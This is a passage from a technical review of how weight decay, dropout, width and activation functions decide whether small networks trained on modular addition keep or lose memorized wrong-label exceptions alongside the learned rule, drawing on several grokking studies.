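At λ = 20, the network first learned the rule and lost its memorized exceptions, as it did at λ = 15, but then its weights kept shrinking towards zero and it lost the rule too. Doshi and colleagues call this forgetting and offer a rough explanation. Once a network of squaring neurons has learned the rule, its gradient shrinks faster than its weights do. So if weight decay starts to exceed the gradient opposing it, that gradient weakens and the weights collapse.

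They saw this only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. They argue that with plain gradient descent, the weights would settle where the gradient and the decay balance. However, Pracher and colleagues found something similar with plain gradient descent in networks trained on addition mod 23 with correct labels. With a learning rate of 1.43 and λ = 0.00125, for example, training accuracy rose above 90% and later fell below it. Their definition of forgetting doesn't require the network to have generalized first, so this may be a different process.

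Weight decay can erase the exceptions and keep the rule only within a limited range of strengths, because stronger decay erases the rule as well. A developer who wanted decay to remove memorized wrong labels, or an experimenter who wanted to see a restriction disappear, would need a strength in that range. In Doshi and colleagues' main setting, λ = 15 was inside the range and λ = 20 was above it.

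### Keeping exceptions while decay produces the rule

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two roles of weight decay more clearly. They used addition mod 113 and trained on 80% of the pairs, or about 10,200. A tenth of these, about 1,020, had random labels. The network had 2,000 hidden neurons with the smooth activation GELU. They trained it with Adam on cross-entropy loss and added weight decay to the loss as a penalty. They recorded accuracy separately for ordinary examples, exceptions and unseen pairs, which avoids the ambiguity in Doshi and colleagues' categories.

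| λ | Ordinary training examples | Exceptions | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | learned | lost | learned |
| 0.001 | training does not converge | – | – |

The result at λ = 0.0001 is the clearest evidence that a network can generalize under weight decay and still keep its memorized exceptions. The network didn't learn the rule without decay, but at this strength it learned the rule and kept nearly all of the exceptions. Doshi and colleagues' example of coexistence doesn't show this, because their network learned the rule without help from decay.

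The run's one weakness is that Wang and colleagues lowered the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training. As the learning rate falls, both learning and weight shrinkage slow to a halt, so the network might have lost its exceptions later if training had continued at full speed.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* largely removes this doubt. Its networks trained for 200,000 steps under AdamW, with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001 that stayed constant after the first ten steps. Decay alone would have reduced any weight to about two billionths of its starting size in that time. Networks with enough neurons still fitted all their wrong labels, so the exceptions can't have survived merely because decay was slow, and training must have kept restoring them. These networks reached 100% training accuracy quickly and improved greatly on unseen pairs only later, which is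 grokking in the usual sense. How well they generalized in the end depended on their size and on the share of wrong labels.

Both sets of experiments also found that networks learn wrong labels early. At the start of training, the loss on exceptions fell faster than the loss on ordinary examples, although no rule connects the exceptions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to coincidences in the data. Early on, the network learns an example faster if other examples share one of its two numbers and have the same label. Two different pairs that share a number in the same position never have the same sum, so an ordinary example can match the label of such a neighbour only if the neighbour's label is wrong. In a full table with a tenth of the labels wrong, an ordinary example has about 0.2 of these matches on average, while an exception has about two because its random label can match any neighbour's.

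To check this explanation, they replaced the random labels with answers from a second, more complicated formula that never repeats an answer in any row or column of the table. The advantage then went to whichever group of labels was in the minority, as their theory had predicted. This matters for cleanup because the network stores the exceptions before the Fourier circuit has formed. If it later answers an exception with the rule, it has lost the answer it had stored.

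### Why decay strengths can't be compared directly

Doshi and colleagues' network lost its exceptions and kept the rule at a weight decay of λ = 15. Wang and colleagues' network did the same at λ = 0.0005. The two values differ by a factor of 30,000, mostly because the optimizers use λ differently.

Under AdamW, weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to λ times the learning rate. This fraction is 15% for Doshi and colleagues' full inversion and 5% for their partial inversion. It is 0.1% for the settings of Power and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues, and 0.01% for the long runs in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. Some of the exceptions in Doshi and colleagues' network thus survived decay of 5% per step, 50 times the rate in the standard grokking experiment.

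Shrinkage per step doesn't fully measure how hard it is to keep an exception, because a higher learning rate speeds up the decay and the rebuilding of weights equally. Xie and Li derived a limit of 1/λ on the size of each weight, assuming that training converges. This limit depends only on λ, and is 0.2 at λ = 5 and 0.067 at λ = 15.

By Doshi and colleagues' exact formula, a Fourier circuit with 500 squaring neurons brings the rule answer's output up to its target of 1 when the waves in its weights have a height of 0.159. The limit on weight size allows such waves at λ = 5, but at λ = 15, cosine waves of the greatest permitted height would produce an output of only about 0.07. The rule answer's output can still be the largest at that size, but the limit leaves little room for anything else. If most weights are at the limit, training can do little more than give each one the sign that lowers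 the total loss. When many examples share a weight, the ordinary ones will usually outweigh a single exception. This may be why the network lost its exceptions at a weight decay strength at which it could still add.

Wang and colleagues' main experiments have no single rate of shrinkage, because they used plain Adam with a penalty in the loss. In that setup, a weight whose gradients have been small shrinks much faster than one whose gradients have been large. They found that they needed about 1,000 times as much decay with AdamW to reproduce their results. By that estimate, their network would keep its exceptions at an AdamW strength of about 0.1, lose them at 0.5 and collapse at 1.

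The value of 0.1 agrees well with the long runs that kept their exceptions at the same strength and learning rate. The value of 1 doesn't apply to other networks, because transformers grok without trouble at this standard setting. Wang and colleagues found that even in their own network, Adam suppressed the wrong labels better than AdamW did, so the factor of 1,000 is only a rough guide.

### Loss functions, architectures and other tasks

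The loss function affects how easily decay can separate the rule from its exceptions. When Doshi and colleagues switched from squared error to cross-entropy, they needed much more regularization to get comparable results, and inversion occurred only in a narrow band of decay strengths. Above that band, the network neither fit its training set nor generalized. Wang and colleagues, also using cross-entropy, found a similar pattern: their network kept its exceptions at one strength, lost them at five times that strength, and couldn't train at ten times. Most grokking experiments use cross-entropy, so an experimenter who tries only two or three values of λ could easily miss the band and conclude that decay never removes exceptions selectively.

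A restriction may also fail to coexist with the rule by damaging it. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the pairs mod 97, using cross-entropy and the standard AdamW settings. With correct labels, the networks answered 99.98% of unseen pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 92.7% when 5% of the training labels were wrong, to 55% at 10%, and to 21% at 15%. At 30%, it was 0.4%, no better than guessing. Swaroop saved a copy of each network when it first reached 99% training accuracy, by which point it had stored most of its wrong labels.

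Power and colleagues used the same learning rate and λ as Swaroop, and reported little harm from up to 1,000 outliers. But their transformer had more than five times as many parameters as Swaroop's networks, and it needed more training data as the number of outliers grew. Swaroop's training set had about 2,800 pairs. Making 5% of them exceptions, only 141 pairs, lowered the network's accuracy on new pairs by 7 percentage points. The network had still found the rule, and Swaroop recovered 95.8% accuracy from the worst networks by replacing their weights with clean waves of the same frequencies.

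Other regularization methods can remove exceptions too. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. In the main network Doshi and colleagues studied, increasing dropout changed the outcome from coexistence to inversion, as increasing weight decay did. They reason that the Fourier circuit still works when some neurons are missing because several neurons share each frequency, whereas memorized answers lack this redundancy. Very high dropout left the network with too few working neurons to learn either the rule or the exceptions. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' outputs, also produced inversion in the main network.

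These substitutes for weight decay worked less well in other architectures. Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, and stronger decay again favoured the rule over the exceptions. But dropout mostly prevented these networks from learning, and batch normalization led only to coexistence. The team found weight decay essential for full inversion in both architectures. Decay is therefore the most general known way to remove exceptions, and its effect doesn't depend on squaring neurons.

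A transformer trained on addition with some wrong labels can also keep all its exceptions. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports one that reproduced every wrong label it was trained on and answered 76.8% of unseen pairs correctly. This is far above chance but well below what transformers achieve with correct labels, so memorizing the exceptions may have made the model somewhat worse at learning the rule.

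Doshi and colleagues obtained almost the same pattern of outcomes for multiplication mod 97 as for addition. This was expected because, as Power and colleagues explain, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed, and the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols anyway. The agreement is therefore more a check on the method than evidence about a new kind of rule. In a test on images of handwritten digits with some wrong labels, weight decay again produced full inversion and very strong decay prevented learning, while dropout reduced accuracy on both the training and the test images.

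### From random labels to a deliberate restriction

The optimizer handles a random wrong label in the same way as an exception that the trainer wants the network to keep. Most work on label noise counts inversion as a success because the network has corrected its data, but inversion is a failure for a trainer who relies on a restriction. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) instead treats random labels as facts that a network should remember. In its theoretical model, a network with enough spare capacity can learn both the rule and the facts, and regularization helps determine how the network divides its capacity between them.

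The experiments therefore answer the question well for restrictions made of isolated exceptions that remain in the training data. There is no reason to expect weight decay to affect these exceptions differently from wrong labels that occur equally often.

The experiments can't show whether a restriction holds on inputs outside the training set. The restriction against answering 42 covers 113 pairs, of which only about 34 are in training, and the trainer wants the network to avoid 42 on the other 79 as well. Random labels have no equivalent, because they don't specify a wrong answer for any unseen pair. The usual test counts the rule's answer as right on every unseen pair, so a network that answered 42 on all 79 would be marked correct each time it violated the restriction.

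The 34 pairs also share a label and a sum, so a network might store them more easily than 34 random answers, which have no such pattern. Random labels also usually break the symmetry of addition, because the network may have to give one answer for 100 + 30 and another for 30 + 100. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, a network built to treat both orders alike could not fit ordinary random labels completely, but if it was large enough, it could fit wrong labels that were the same in both orders. The restriction against 42 preserves this symmetry.

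The exceptions also differ in frequency. In the main experiments, between 10% and 35% of the training examples had wrong labels, a far larger share than the restriction against 42 affects. Fewer exceptions should help, since they take up less of the network's capacity, but the rule may also override rare exceptions more easily. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained a small network to reproduce a sine curve that was shifted upwards by 0.8 over one short stretch. This stretch, an exception with a clear pattern, supplied about 15% of the training examples. The network's output there first rose to about 0.65 above the plain sine curve, then fell to 0.43 while the fit elsewhere kept improving, and finally approached the correct 0.8.

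Sabatelli used Adam and describes no weight decay, so the pull towards the rule apparently came from learning the rule itself. The setback was largest, at about 0.5, when the stretch supplied only 2.5% of the examples, and it almost vanished at 40%. One of the four curves in the study produced hardly any setback, so rarity isn't the only factor. Sabatelli's network predicts a continuous quantity and didn't grok, so the parallel with modular addition is loose. Still, the study shows that a network can drift towards the rule on its exceptions and later recover. An experimenter who measured a restriction only once, just after the network learned the rule, could mistake a temporary lapse for permanent erasure.

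## Are lost exceptions deleted or outvoted?

When a network answers an exception with the rule, it may have stopped storing the trained answer, or it may still store that answer but score the rule's answer higher. In the earlier example, 100 + 30 has the label 5, while the rule gives 17. If weight decay has deleted the exception, 5 scores about as low as any other wrong answer. If the rule has outvoted it, 5 scores second to 17, and weakening the Fourier circuit may make the network answer 5 again. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so we have to look at the weights and logits to tell them apart.

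### Sorting neurons by frequency

Neurons of the Fourier circuit have wave-shaped weights, and Doshi and colleagues used this to sort the 500 neurons in their networks. Each neuron has three lists of weights: one for the first number, one for the second and one for the answer. A Fourier transform rewrites a list as a sum of waves, with xₖ as the size of the wave at frequency k. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how far the list concentrates on one frequency:

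- IPR = (sum of |xₖ|⁴) / (sum of |xₖ|²)²

A neuron's IPR is the average over its three lists. For p = 97, a pure wave scores 0.5, because the transform counts every wave twice, at k and at 97 − k. An equal mix of five waves scores 0.1, and random weights score about 0.02. A neuron that responds to a single number, as an entry in a lookup table would, has the lowest possible score, 1/97.

Doshi and colleagues hypothesized that high-IPR neurons carry the rule and low-IPR neurons store the exceptions. In the network trained without weight decay, the IPR scores did form two groups, one high and one low. To find out what each group did, they removed neurons one at a time and measured accuracy separately on exceptions, ordinary training examples and unseen pairs.

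Removing neurons by hand, starting with the lowest IPR, steadily lowered accuracy on the exceptions, while the network still got ordinary examples and unseen pairs right. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. Training with strong weight decay had brought it to the same level, so removing these neurons had much the same effect.

Starting with the highest-IPR neurons had the opposite effect. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell, and the exceptions survived. Accuracy on ordinary training examples also fell, sooner than accuracy on the exceptions. The low-IPR neurons evidently stored the exceptions more firmly than ordinary answers, as one would expect if training stops reinforcing a memorized answer once the rule produces it.

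Stronger decay shifted the whole distribution towards high IPR. There were fewer low-IPR neurons at λ = 5 and almost none at λ = 15. Doshi and colleagues conclude that decay turns memorizing neurons into rule neurons. They found a similar shift in the input weights of one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, but the pruning results come from the two-layer network.

A neuron with a low IPR may do more than memorize. With little or no decay, low-IPR neurons also help cancel the side terms, or noise, that the Fourier circuit leaves in the logits, so removing these neurons can raise the loss on unseen pairs without changing the answers. With strong decay, the rule neurons cancel the side terms instead, by adding weaker waves at other frequencies.

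### Two peaks in the logits

Doshi and colleagues also plotted the logits for four exceptions at each of three decay strengths. Every plot had two peaks, one at the trained answer and one at the rule answer. Without decay, the trained answer had the higher peak. At λ = 5, the two peaks were about equally high, and at λ = 15, the trained answer's peak was far lower than the rule answer's.

The network trained without decay therefore computed the rule answer even on exceptions it answered correctly, but its memorizing neurons gave the memorized answer a higher score. A restriction stored this way hides the forbidden answer without removing it. For example, if the network had learned not to answer 42 on certain pairs, it would still compute 42 on them, and damage to the memorizing neurons would expose that answer.

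When Doshi and colleagues removed high-IPR neurons from the λ = 5 network, accuracy on unseen pairs fell but accuracy on the exceptions rose. The network must therefore still have stored some of the exceptions it had been getting wrong, but the rule had outvoted them. This is the clearest evidence that a network can get an exception wrong without having deleted it.

At λ = 15, the same procedure recovered almost none of the exceptions. Accuracy on them rose slightly towards the end, when few neurons were left. Strong weight decay had apparently deleted most of what the network once stored about them.

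However, pruning by IPR can't fully settle whether lost exceptions are deleted or outvoted. If the remains of an exception lie in the weaker frequencies of a rule neuron, removing that neuron destroys them along with the rule. The low second peak at λ = 15 shows that some trace of the trained answers survived somewhere. Measuring relearning speed would be another way to look for such traces.

Batch normalization produced inversion through a different mechanism. It rescales each neuron's output, then multiplies it by a learned weight. Doshi and colleagues compared networks with and without it, training both on 65% of the pairs with a fifth of the labels wrong. The IPR distributions were similar, and low-IPR neurons remained even in full inversion. But the learned weights were smaller for low-IPR neurons than for high-IPR ones, so the network had scaled down its memorizing neurons without removing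 them. This looks like outvoting, and raising those weights again would test that interpretation. The small training batches also contributed to the result.

In the three-layer ReLU network, batch normalization led only to coexistence, and very low-IPR neurons stayed connected to the input. Doshi and colleagues suspect that this remaining connection is why the network kept its exceptions.

### When exceptions outvote the rule

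In Doshi and colleagues' experiments, the networks followed the rule on new pairs at every decay strength short of collapse. With more wrong labels, the memorized exceptions can override the rule even on new pairs. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* describes two-layer ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy loss on half of the pairs mod 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. At 80%, the training set contains about 5,100 exceptions and fewer than 1,300 correct examples. The trained networks often did badly on unseen pairs, which could mean that they had never learned the rule.

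To check this, the paper uses a frequency filter, which works on each neuron in turn:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the neuron's output weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in the output weights and in both lists of input weights.
3. Put everything that was filtered out into a second, residual network.

The filtered network answered unseen pairs almost perfectly, even after training with 80% wrong labels. The residual network still fitted many of the wrong labels and contributed little on unseen pairs. The original network had learned the rule, but the weights that stored its exceptions masked the rule's effect.

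The filter forces every neuron into the shape of a wave, but it doesn't put the rule in by itself, because each wave's starting point, its phase, comes from training. A neuron helps with addition only if the phases of its two input waves add up to the phase of its output wave. In the trained networks they nearly did, although the match got worse as the share of wrong labels grew.

Swaroop tested a similar method, which replaces a network's weights with clean waves, and used random weights as a control. The control's accuracy was about 1%, no better than guessing. When the method was applied to networks that had just memorized a training set with 30% wrong labels, accuracy on unseen pairs was 68%, compared with 0.1% for the unmodified networks. The rule was therefore already present in a rough form while the networks' outputs still relied on memorization.

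The filter shows that the weights contain the rule, but it doesn't divide the original computation exactly into rule and memory, because a ReLU neuron's response to a sum of two inputs isn't the sum of its responses to each. The outputs of the filtered and residual networks therefore don't add up to the output of the original.

### Why removing whole neurons recovers less

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* also reports a test closer to Doshi and colleagues' pruning. The test ranks neurons by the IPR of their output weights, or by "strength", the largest contribution a neuron could make to any logit. The top-ranked neurons form a rule network, with the cut-off chosen to maximize accuracy on a separate set of correct examples. For the exceptions, the test uses the smallest group of neurons from the bottom of the ranking that can still reproduce them.

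The two rankings largely agreed. Selecting neurons by either one improved accuracy on unseen pairs, especially when few labels were wrong, but by much less than the filter did. Filtering only the selected neurons also worked less well than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have carried part of the rule.

IPR can miss a weak wave in a neuron's weights. Suppose the wave accounts for a fifth of the sum of the neuron's squared weights and the rest is random. The neuron's IPR is then about 0.03, compared with 0.02 for purely random weights and 0.5 for a pure wave. This ranks it near the bottom, so pruning by IPR would remove its wave. Keeping the neuron would also keep the random part. The filter instead removes the random part within each neuron and keeps the wave, and hundreds of weak waves can then add up to a reliable answer.

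Changing the neurons' activation function after training gave further evidence of sharing. A ReLU neuron outputs its input x if x is positive and zero otherwise, or x/2 + |x|/2. The mirrored version, which responds only to negative inputs, outputs −x/2 + |x|/2. Swapping one for the other reverses the sign of x/2 and leaves |x|/2 unchanged. In the paper's networks, this swap preserved or improved accuracy on unseen pairs but lowered accuracy on the exceptions.

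The rule is safe because it has to come from the |x|/2 part of the neurons' response. Summed over all neurons, the x/2 part gives each answer one score that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. Averaged over all pairs, these scores are no higher for the right answer than for any other, so they can't produce the rule. But they can help store an exception by raising its label's score whenever one of its two numbers appears. The same neurons can therefore support the rule through the |x|/2 part and help store exceptions through the x/2 part.

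### Separate neurons or shared ones?

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Doshi and colleagues | *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 500, squaring | 17 to 4,097, mostly ReLU |
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Wrong labels | 35% in the pruning experiments | up to 80% |
| Weight decay (AdamW) | 0, 5 and 15 in the pruning experiments | 0.1 by default |
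| Effect of removing low-ranked neurons | exceptions lost, rule kept | rule improves somewhat |

The share of wrong labels probably explains part of the contrast, because networks trained on more wrong labels had fewer high-IPR neurons. The type of neuron may also matter, because squaring neurons give the same output for x and −x and so have no x/2 part in which to store exceptions. But neuron type can't be the whole explanation, since the filter also improved networks of squaring neurons.

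The results conflict less than they may seem to. In the wider ReLU networks, the group of neurons that best carried the rule shared no neurons with the smallest group that could reproduce the exceptions. A network can therefore store its exceptions mainly in some neurons while spreading the rule thinly over nearly all of them. The filter also separated the rule from the exceptions only partly. In a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies of the output weights raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 77% to 88%, but the network still gave the trained answer on 37% of its exceptions.

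Evidence for a closer kind of sharing comes from ordinary addition of four-digit numbers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small four-layer transformers on 40,000 sums, 5% of them with wrong answers. The networks learned in the opposite order to grokking. By step 4,000 they gave the correct answers to almost all of the exceptions, although they had never seen those answers, and they memorized the wrong ones only later.

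Du and colleagues then read out the first digit of the network's provisional answer at each layer. One layer before the end, it was correct on about half of the exceptions and matched the wrong label on about a tenth. At the last layer, it matched the wrong label almost every time. As in Doshi and colleagues' plots, the network computed the rule answer and then overrode it.

They also traced individual exceptions to individual neurons. The training set contained 3536 + 4028 = 6108, where the correct sum is 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error kept roughly the same overall pattern of responses after memorization, but its response to this sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the upper layers' earlier responses removed most of the memorized errors and left addition intact. The network had stored the exception by adjusting a neuron it already used for addition. This shows that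 such storage is possible, but not that grokking produces it, because four-digit addition has no wrap-around and these networks didn't memorize before learning to add.

The optimizer also affects how many neurons a network uses for the rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks on addition mod 31 with correct labels only. Under Adam with weight decay added to the loss, the networks used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer for the rule. This rose to 254 when the gradients were rescaled so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal. The networks learned the same algorithm either way, and accuracy on unseen pairs was only about two percentage points lower with rescaling.

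Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use if its learning signal is strong relative to the weight decay acting on it. They were able to spread the rule over more neurons after the network had grokked, without changing its accuracy. Separate groups of rule neurons and memorizing neurons may therefore be a product of one training method and may not appear under another.

### Can decay remove an exception from a shared neuron?

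If exceptions have their own neurons, decay could remove the exceptions and leave the rule in place. The memorizing neurons would shrink or turn into rule neurons, and the rule would lose at most some help with its side terms. Wang and colleagues' network behaved roughly like this. Most of its neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew each concentrated on one frequency. The correct examples drove nearly all of that growth, with almost no contribution from the wrong labels.

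Weight decay could remove exceptions even from neurons that also serve the rule. Decay shrinks all of a neuron's weights by the same proportion, so it also shrinks each of the waves that make up those weights by that proportion. But training can rebuild the wave that serves the rule while the others fade. Decay can then do slowly what the frequency filter does in one step, and the neuron survives without its exceptions. In experiments by He and colleagues, decay pruned the weaker frequencies within neurons in this way, though the labels were correct. Wang and colleagues' theory also suggests this, since it treats the frequencies in a neuron as growing or dying separately, but it covers only the early part of training, while the weights are small.

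Stronger decay also made the ReLU networks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* fit fewer of their wrong labels, even though those networks spread the rule across most of their neurons. Sharing neurons with the rule therefore doesn't protect exceptions from decay.

Sharing may still change how much decay an exception can withstand. Adjusting an existing neuron, as Du and colleagues' network did, probably takes less extra weight than building a new one, which should help the exception survive. But AdamW most strongly protects weights that serve only that exception, and a shared weight loses this advantage. It isn't known which effect is larger. A restriction stored in shared neurons would also be harder to find, since a search for low-IPR neurons could miss it, making it look as if decay had deleted it.

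## Do larger networks keep exceptions that smaller ones lose?

At the same strength of weight decay, a larger network can usually keep fitting wrong labels where a smaller one follows the rule instead. Stronger decay offsets this advantage, so the outcome depends on both network size and decay strength. A simplified model that can be solved exactly shows why spare capacity helps.

### A model that counts both rules and facts

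In the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, each training input is a list of d random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and labels the input +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. A share ε of the inputs are facts, whose labels come from a coin toss instead. The training data doesn't mark which inputs are facts.

About half of the coin-toss labels agree with the rule by chance, so the data are the same as under ordinary label noise, where the rule labels every input and a share ε/2 of the labels then flip at random. The only difference is that Farné and colleagues count errors on the facts as well as on new inputs. A learner that followed the rule perfectly would get about half of the facts wrong, which is no better than guessing.

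Their learners minimize the training loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Because this penalty is part of the loss, its λ values don't carry over to AdamW.

### How spare capacity separates the rule from the facts

The simplest learner is linear, so it computes its own weighted sum of the inputs. It recalls the facts best when λ is close to zero, and its recall gets steadily worse as λ rises. It learns the rule best at an intermediate λ, because the facts distort its weights when λ is too low and the penalty distorts them when λ is too high. No λ makes both kinds of error small, because the model has only d weights, and weights that match the rule carry no information about the coin tosses.

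Farné and colleagues add capacity by passing the inputs through a layer of fixed, random neurons and training only the output weights. With more neurons, the model gets better at combining the two tasks, and it can recall every fact only if it has enough neurons. As the layer grows without limit, the model becomes kernel regression, which predicts a label from the similarity between the new input and each training input, as measured by a formula called the kernel.

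The kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and two numbers describe everything about it that matters here. The first, μ₁, measures the part of the similarity that grows in proportion to the overlap between the inputs. This part combines evidence from all the training examples, so the model can use it to learn the rule. The second, μ⋆, measures the rest of the similarity, which is close to zero between different inputs and large only between an input and itself. This part lets the model memorize the correct answer for one training example while leaving its other answers almost unchanged.

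For squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the penalty that gives the fewest errors on new inputs:

- best λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆², or zero if this is negative

The private part is subtracted because it absorbs the facts and so protects the rule from them, much as a penalty would. If 10% of the examples are facts, the bracket equals 0.94. A kernel with μ⋆² = 0.94 μ₁² therefore learns the rule best with no penalty, which also lets it recall every fact. If the private part is smaller, the model needs some penalty to learn the rule well, and that penalty makes it forget facts. If the private part is larger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

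The table shows what their formulas predict for a training set in which 10% of the examples are facts and there are 2.2 examples per input dimension, using the best λ for each model. Erf is a smooth S-shaped activation.

| Model | μ⋆² / μ₁² | Errors on new inputs | Errors on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 20.8% | 24% |
| Erf neurons | 0.09 | 20.8% | 17% |
| ReLU neurons | 0.36 | 20.8% | 1% |
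| Ideal kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% |

No method could get below 20.1% error on new inputs with these data. The four models do equally well on new inputs, although the linear one has lost many more facts than the one with ReLU neurons. With the hinge loss, which ignores examples once their margin is large enough, a small conflict always remains between learning the rule and keeping the facts, so a model that learns the rule as well as possible loses some facts.

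### Width and decay in modular addition

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* tests nine widths, from 17 to 4,097 neurons, in networks that learn their own features. The narrow networks couldn't fit all the wrong labels and often gave the rule's answer on wrongly labelled pairs. They were also less confident on new pairs. Accuracy on new pairs fell as the width approached the point where a network could just fit every label, then rose again beyond it, a pattern called double descent.

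Past that point, larger networks kept their exceptions and generalized at least as well as smaller ones. Stronger decay moved the point to larger widths. A network that fits every wrong label under weak decay can therefore lose some of them under stronger decay, and a wider network may keep them under the same decay. The exact widths are uncertain because the runs used a single random seed by default. However, double descent also appeared with three optimizers, with training sets of 40%, 50% and 60% of the pairs, and in subtraction and multiplication.

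How much extra width helps a network learn the rule depends on its activation function. With squaring or GELU activations, accuracy on new pairs stopped rising at some width, while ReLU networks kept improving. The paper's tentative explanation is that the symmetry of squaring and GELU limits how a network can store exceptions without disturbing the rule.

Doshi and colleagues found a similar contrast between networks with 500 and 5,000 neurons. With squaring neurons and no decay, the wider network avoided partial inversion, but it learned the rule while keeping the exceptions under a smaller range of conditions and generalized slightly worse. They attribute this to its greater capacity to memorize. With ReLU neurons, the wider network did far better. The narrow one often failed to learn either its training set or the rule, and the extra width largely removed this failure. More capacity thus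 helps networks keep exceptions, but it also makes some networks more likely to memorize everything and never learn the rule.

They also trained squaring networks of 500 to 10,000 neurons at λ = 1 and removed as many low-IPR neurons as they could without harming generalization. The number of neurons needed to compute the rule, averaged over 40 runs at each width, grew more slowly than the width. A wider network therefore has a larger share of neurons that aren't needed to compute the rule.

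A rough calculation suggests that, under AdamW, ten times as many squaring neurons could offset 2.15 times as much weight decay. Xie and Li found that each weight's magnitude is at most 1/λ once training has converged. A squaring neuron contributes a product of three weights to the output, so the largest output that N neurons can produce is proportional to N/λ³. At λ = 15, the output calculated earlier for cosine waves at the limit would rise from 0.07 to 0.74 with 5,000 neurons, much nearer the target of 1. ReLU neurons multiply only two weights, so their largest output is proportional to N/λ², and ten times as many could offset 3.2 times as much decay. These factors matter only when decay is strong enough to hold many weights at the limit.

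If weight decay penalizes squared weights, adding copies of a neuron doesn't by itself help a network keep exceptions. Splitting one ReLU neuron into ten copies, each with weights 1/√10 as large, leaves both the output and the sum of the squared weights unchanged. To help, the added neurons have to do something different, such as responding to an exception with less effect on other pairs.

### How much room does a restriction need?

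Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small two-layer transformers can store about 0.785 bits of random labels per parameter. One answer modulo 113 takes 6.8 bits, so the 34 exceptions in the restriction against answering 42 take about 230 bits, or about 300 parameters. That is less than a thousandth of the parameters in Power and colleagues' transformer. Learning a rule also uses some of a network's capacity, but not enough to reduce the room for exceptions a thousandfold.

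A network of ordinary size is therefore unlikely to lose a small restriction for lack of room. Lack of room doesn't explain Doshi and colleagues' main result either. Their 500-neuron network had 145,500 weights. If the same capacity applied to it, storing its 1,650 or so exceptions would have taken only about 14,000 weights, yet it lost many of them at λ = 5. Decay penalizes the weights that store each answer, even when the network has plenty of room.

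Size may also affect the order in which a network learns. In Song and Ye's experiments, the time needed to memorize random labels rose steeply with the share of the network's capacity they filled. The fitted formula gives about 15 epochs when the labels fill 2% of capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Small transformers learned modular division without memorizing first, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set, because they found the rule sooner.

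Exceptions in small networks could be at a disadvantage if they are learned late. In the earlier break-even calculation, an exception circuit that already works can survive at decay strengths where a new one can't form. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, wrong labels had a head start even in networks that couldn't fit them all in the end, so small networks may learn exceptions early too.

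### When the network learns its own features

The Rules-and-Facts model can't describe how a network learns modular addition, because none of the model's fixed features match the rule and the network has to build its own counterpart to μ₁. A fixed measure of similarity that treats all numbers alike depends only on whether two pairs share a number. The pairs (100, 30) and (101, 29) have the same sum but share no number, so by this measure they are no more alike than two pairs with different sums.

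In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-feature learner with this symmetry can't generalize on modular addition unless its training set contains at least some constant share of all pairs, however large p is. Two-layer networks that learn their features can generalize from a share that shrinks as p grows, roughly in proportion to 1/p^(1/3), if they fit the training set with large margins and no very large weights. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) likewise reports that infinitely wide networks with fixed features don't grok such tasks.

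Mohamadi and colleagues also found that the features of two-layer networks barely changed until the networks had fitted their training examples, then changed drastically. A fixed-feature model may therefore describe the memorization phase fairly well, when the network stores both ordinary answers and exceptions, but it stops applying as the Fourier circuit forms.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes a kernel method with an added feature-learning step that groks modular arithmetic much as neural networks do. The paper concludes that circuit efficiency and weight size can't be a general explanation of grokking. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that weight decay leaves memorized exceptions intact in networks trained with it.

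Learned features can also ease the conflict between rules and facts. Farné and colleagues tested this with 6,144 pictures. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on the 1,228 pictures of cars. They trained each network without weight decay, froze everything except the output layer, and refitted that layer under a range of penalties. With random, untrained features, the best penalty for cats and dogs erased the labels of a substantial share of the cars. Trained features from a two-layer network reduced errors on both the rule and the facts but left some conflict. With trained features from a four-layer network, the best penalty for cats and dogs preserved every car label.

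The two trained networks had about the same number of weights, roughly 2.7 million, so size doesn't explain the difference. Depth may not explain it either, because the networks also differed in other ways, such as how much they shrank the pictures. The cars are also an easier case than exceptions in modular addition, where nothing about a pair such as (100, 30) marks it as an exception and the network must override the rule's answer. A network can recognize a car from the picture, and the rule gives no conflicting answer for cars.

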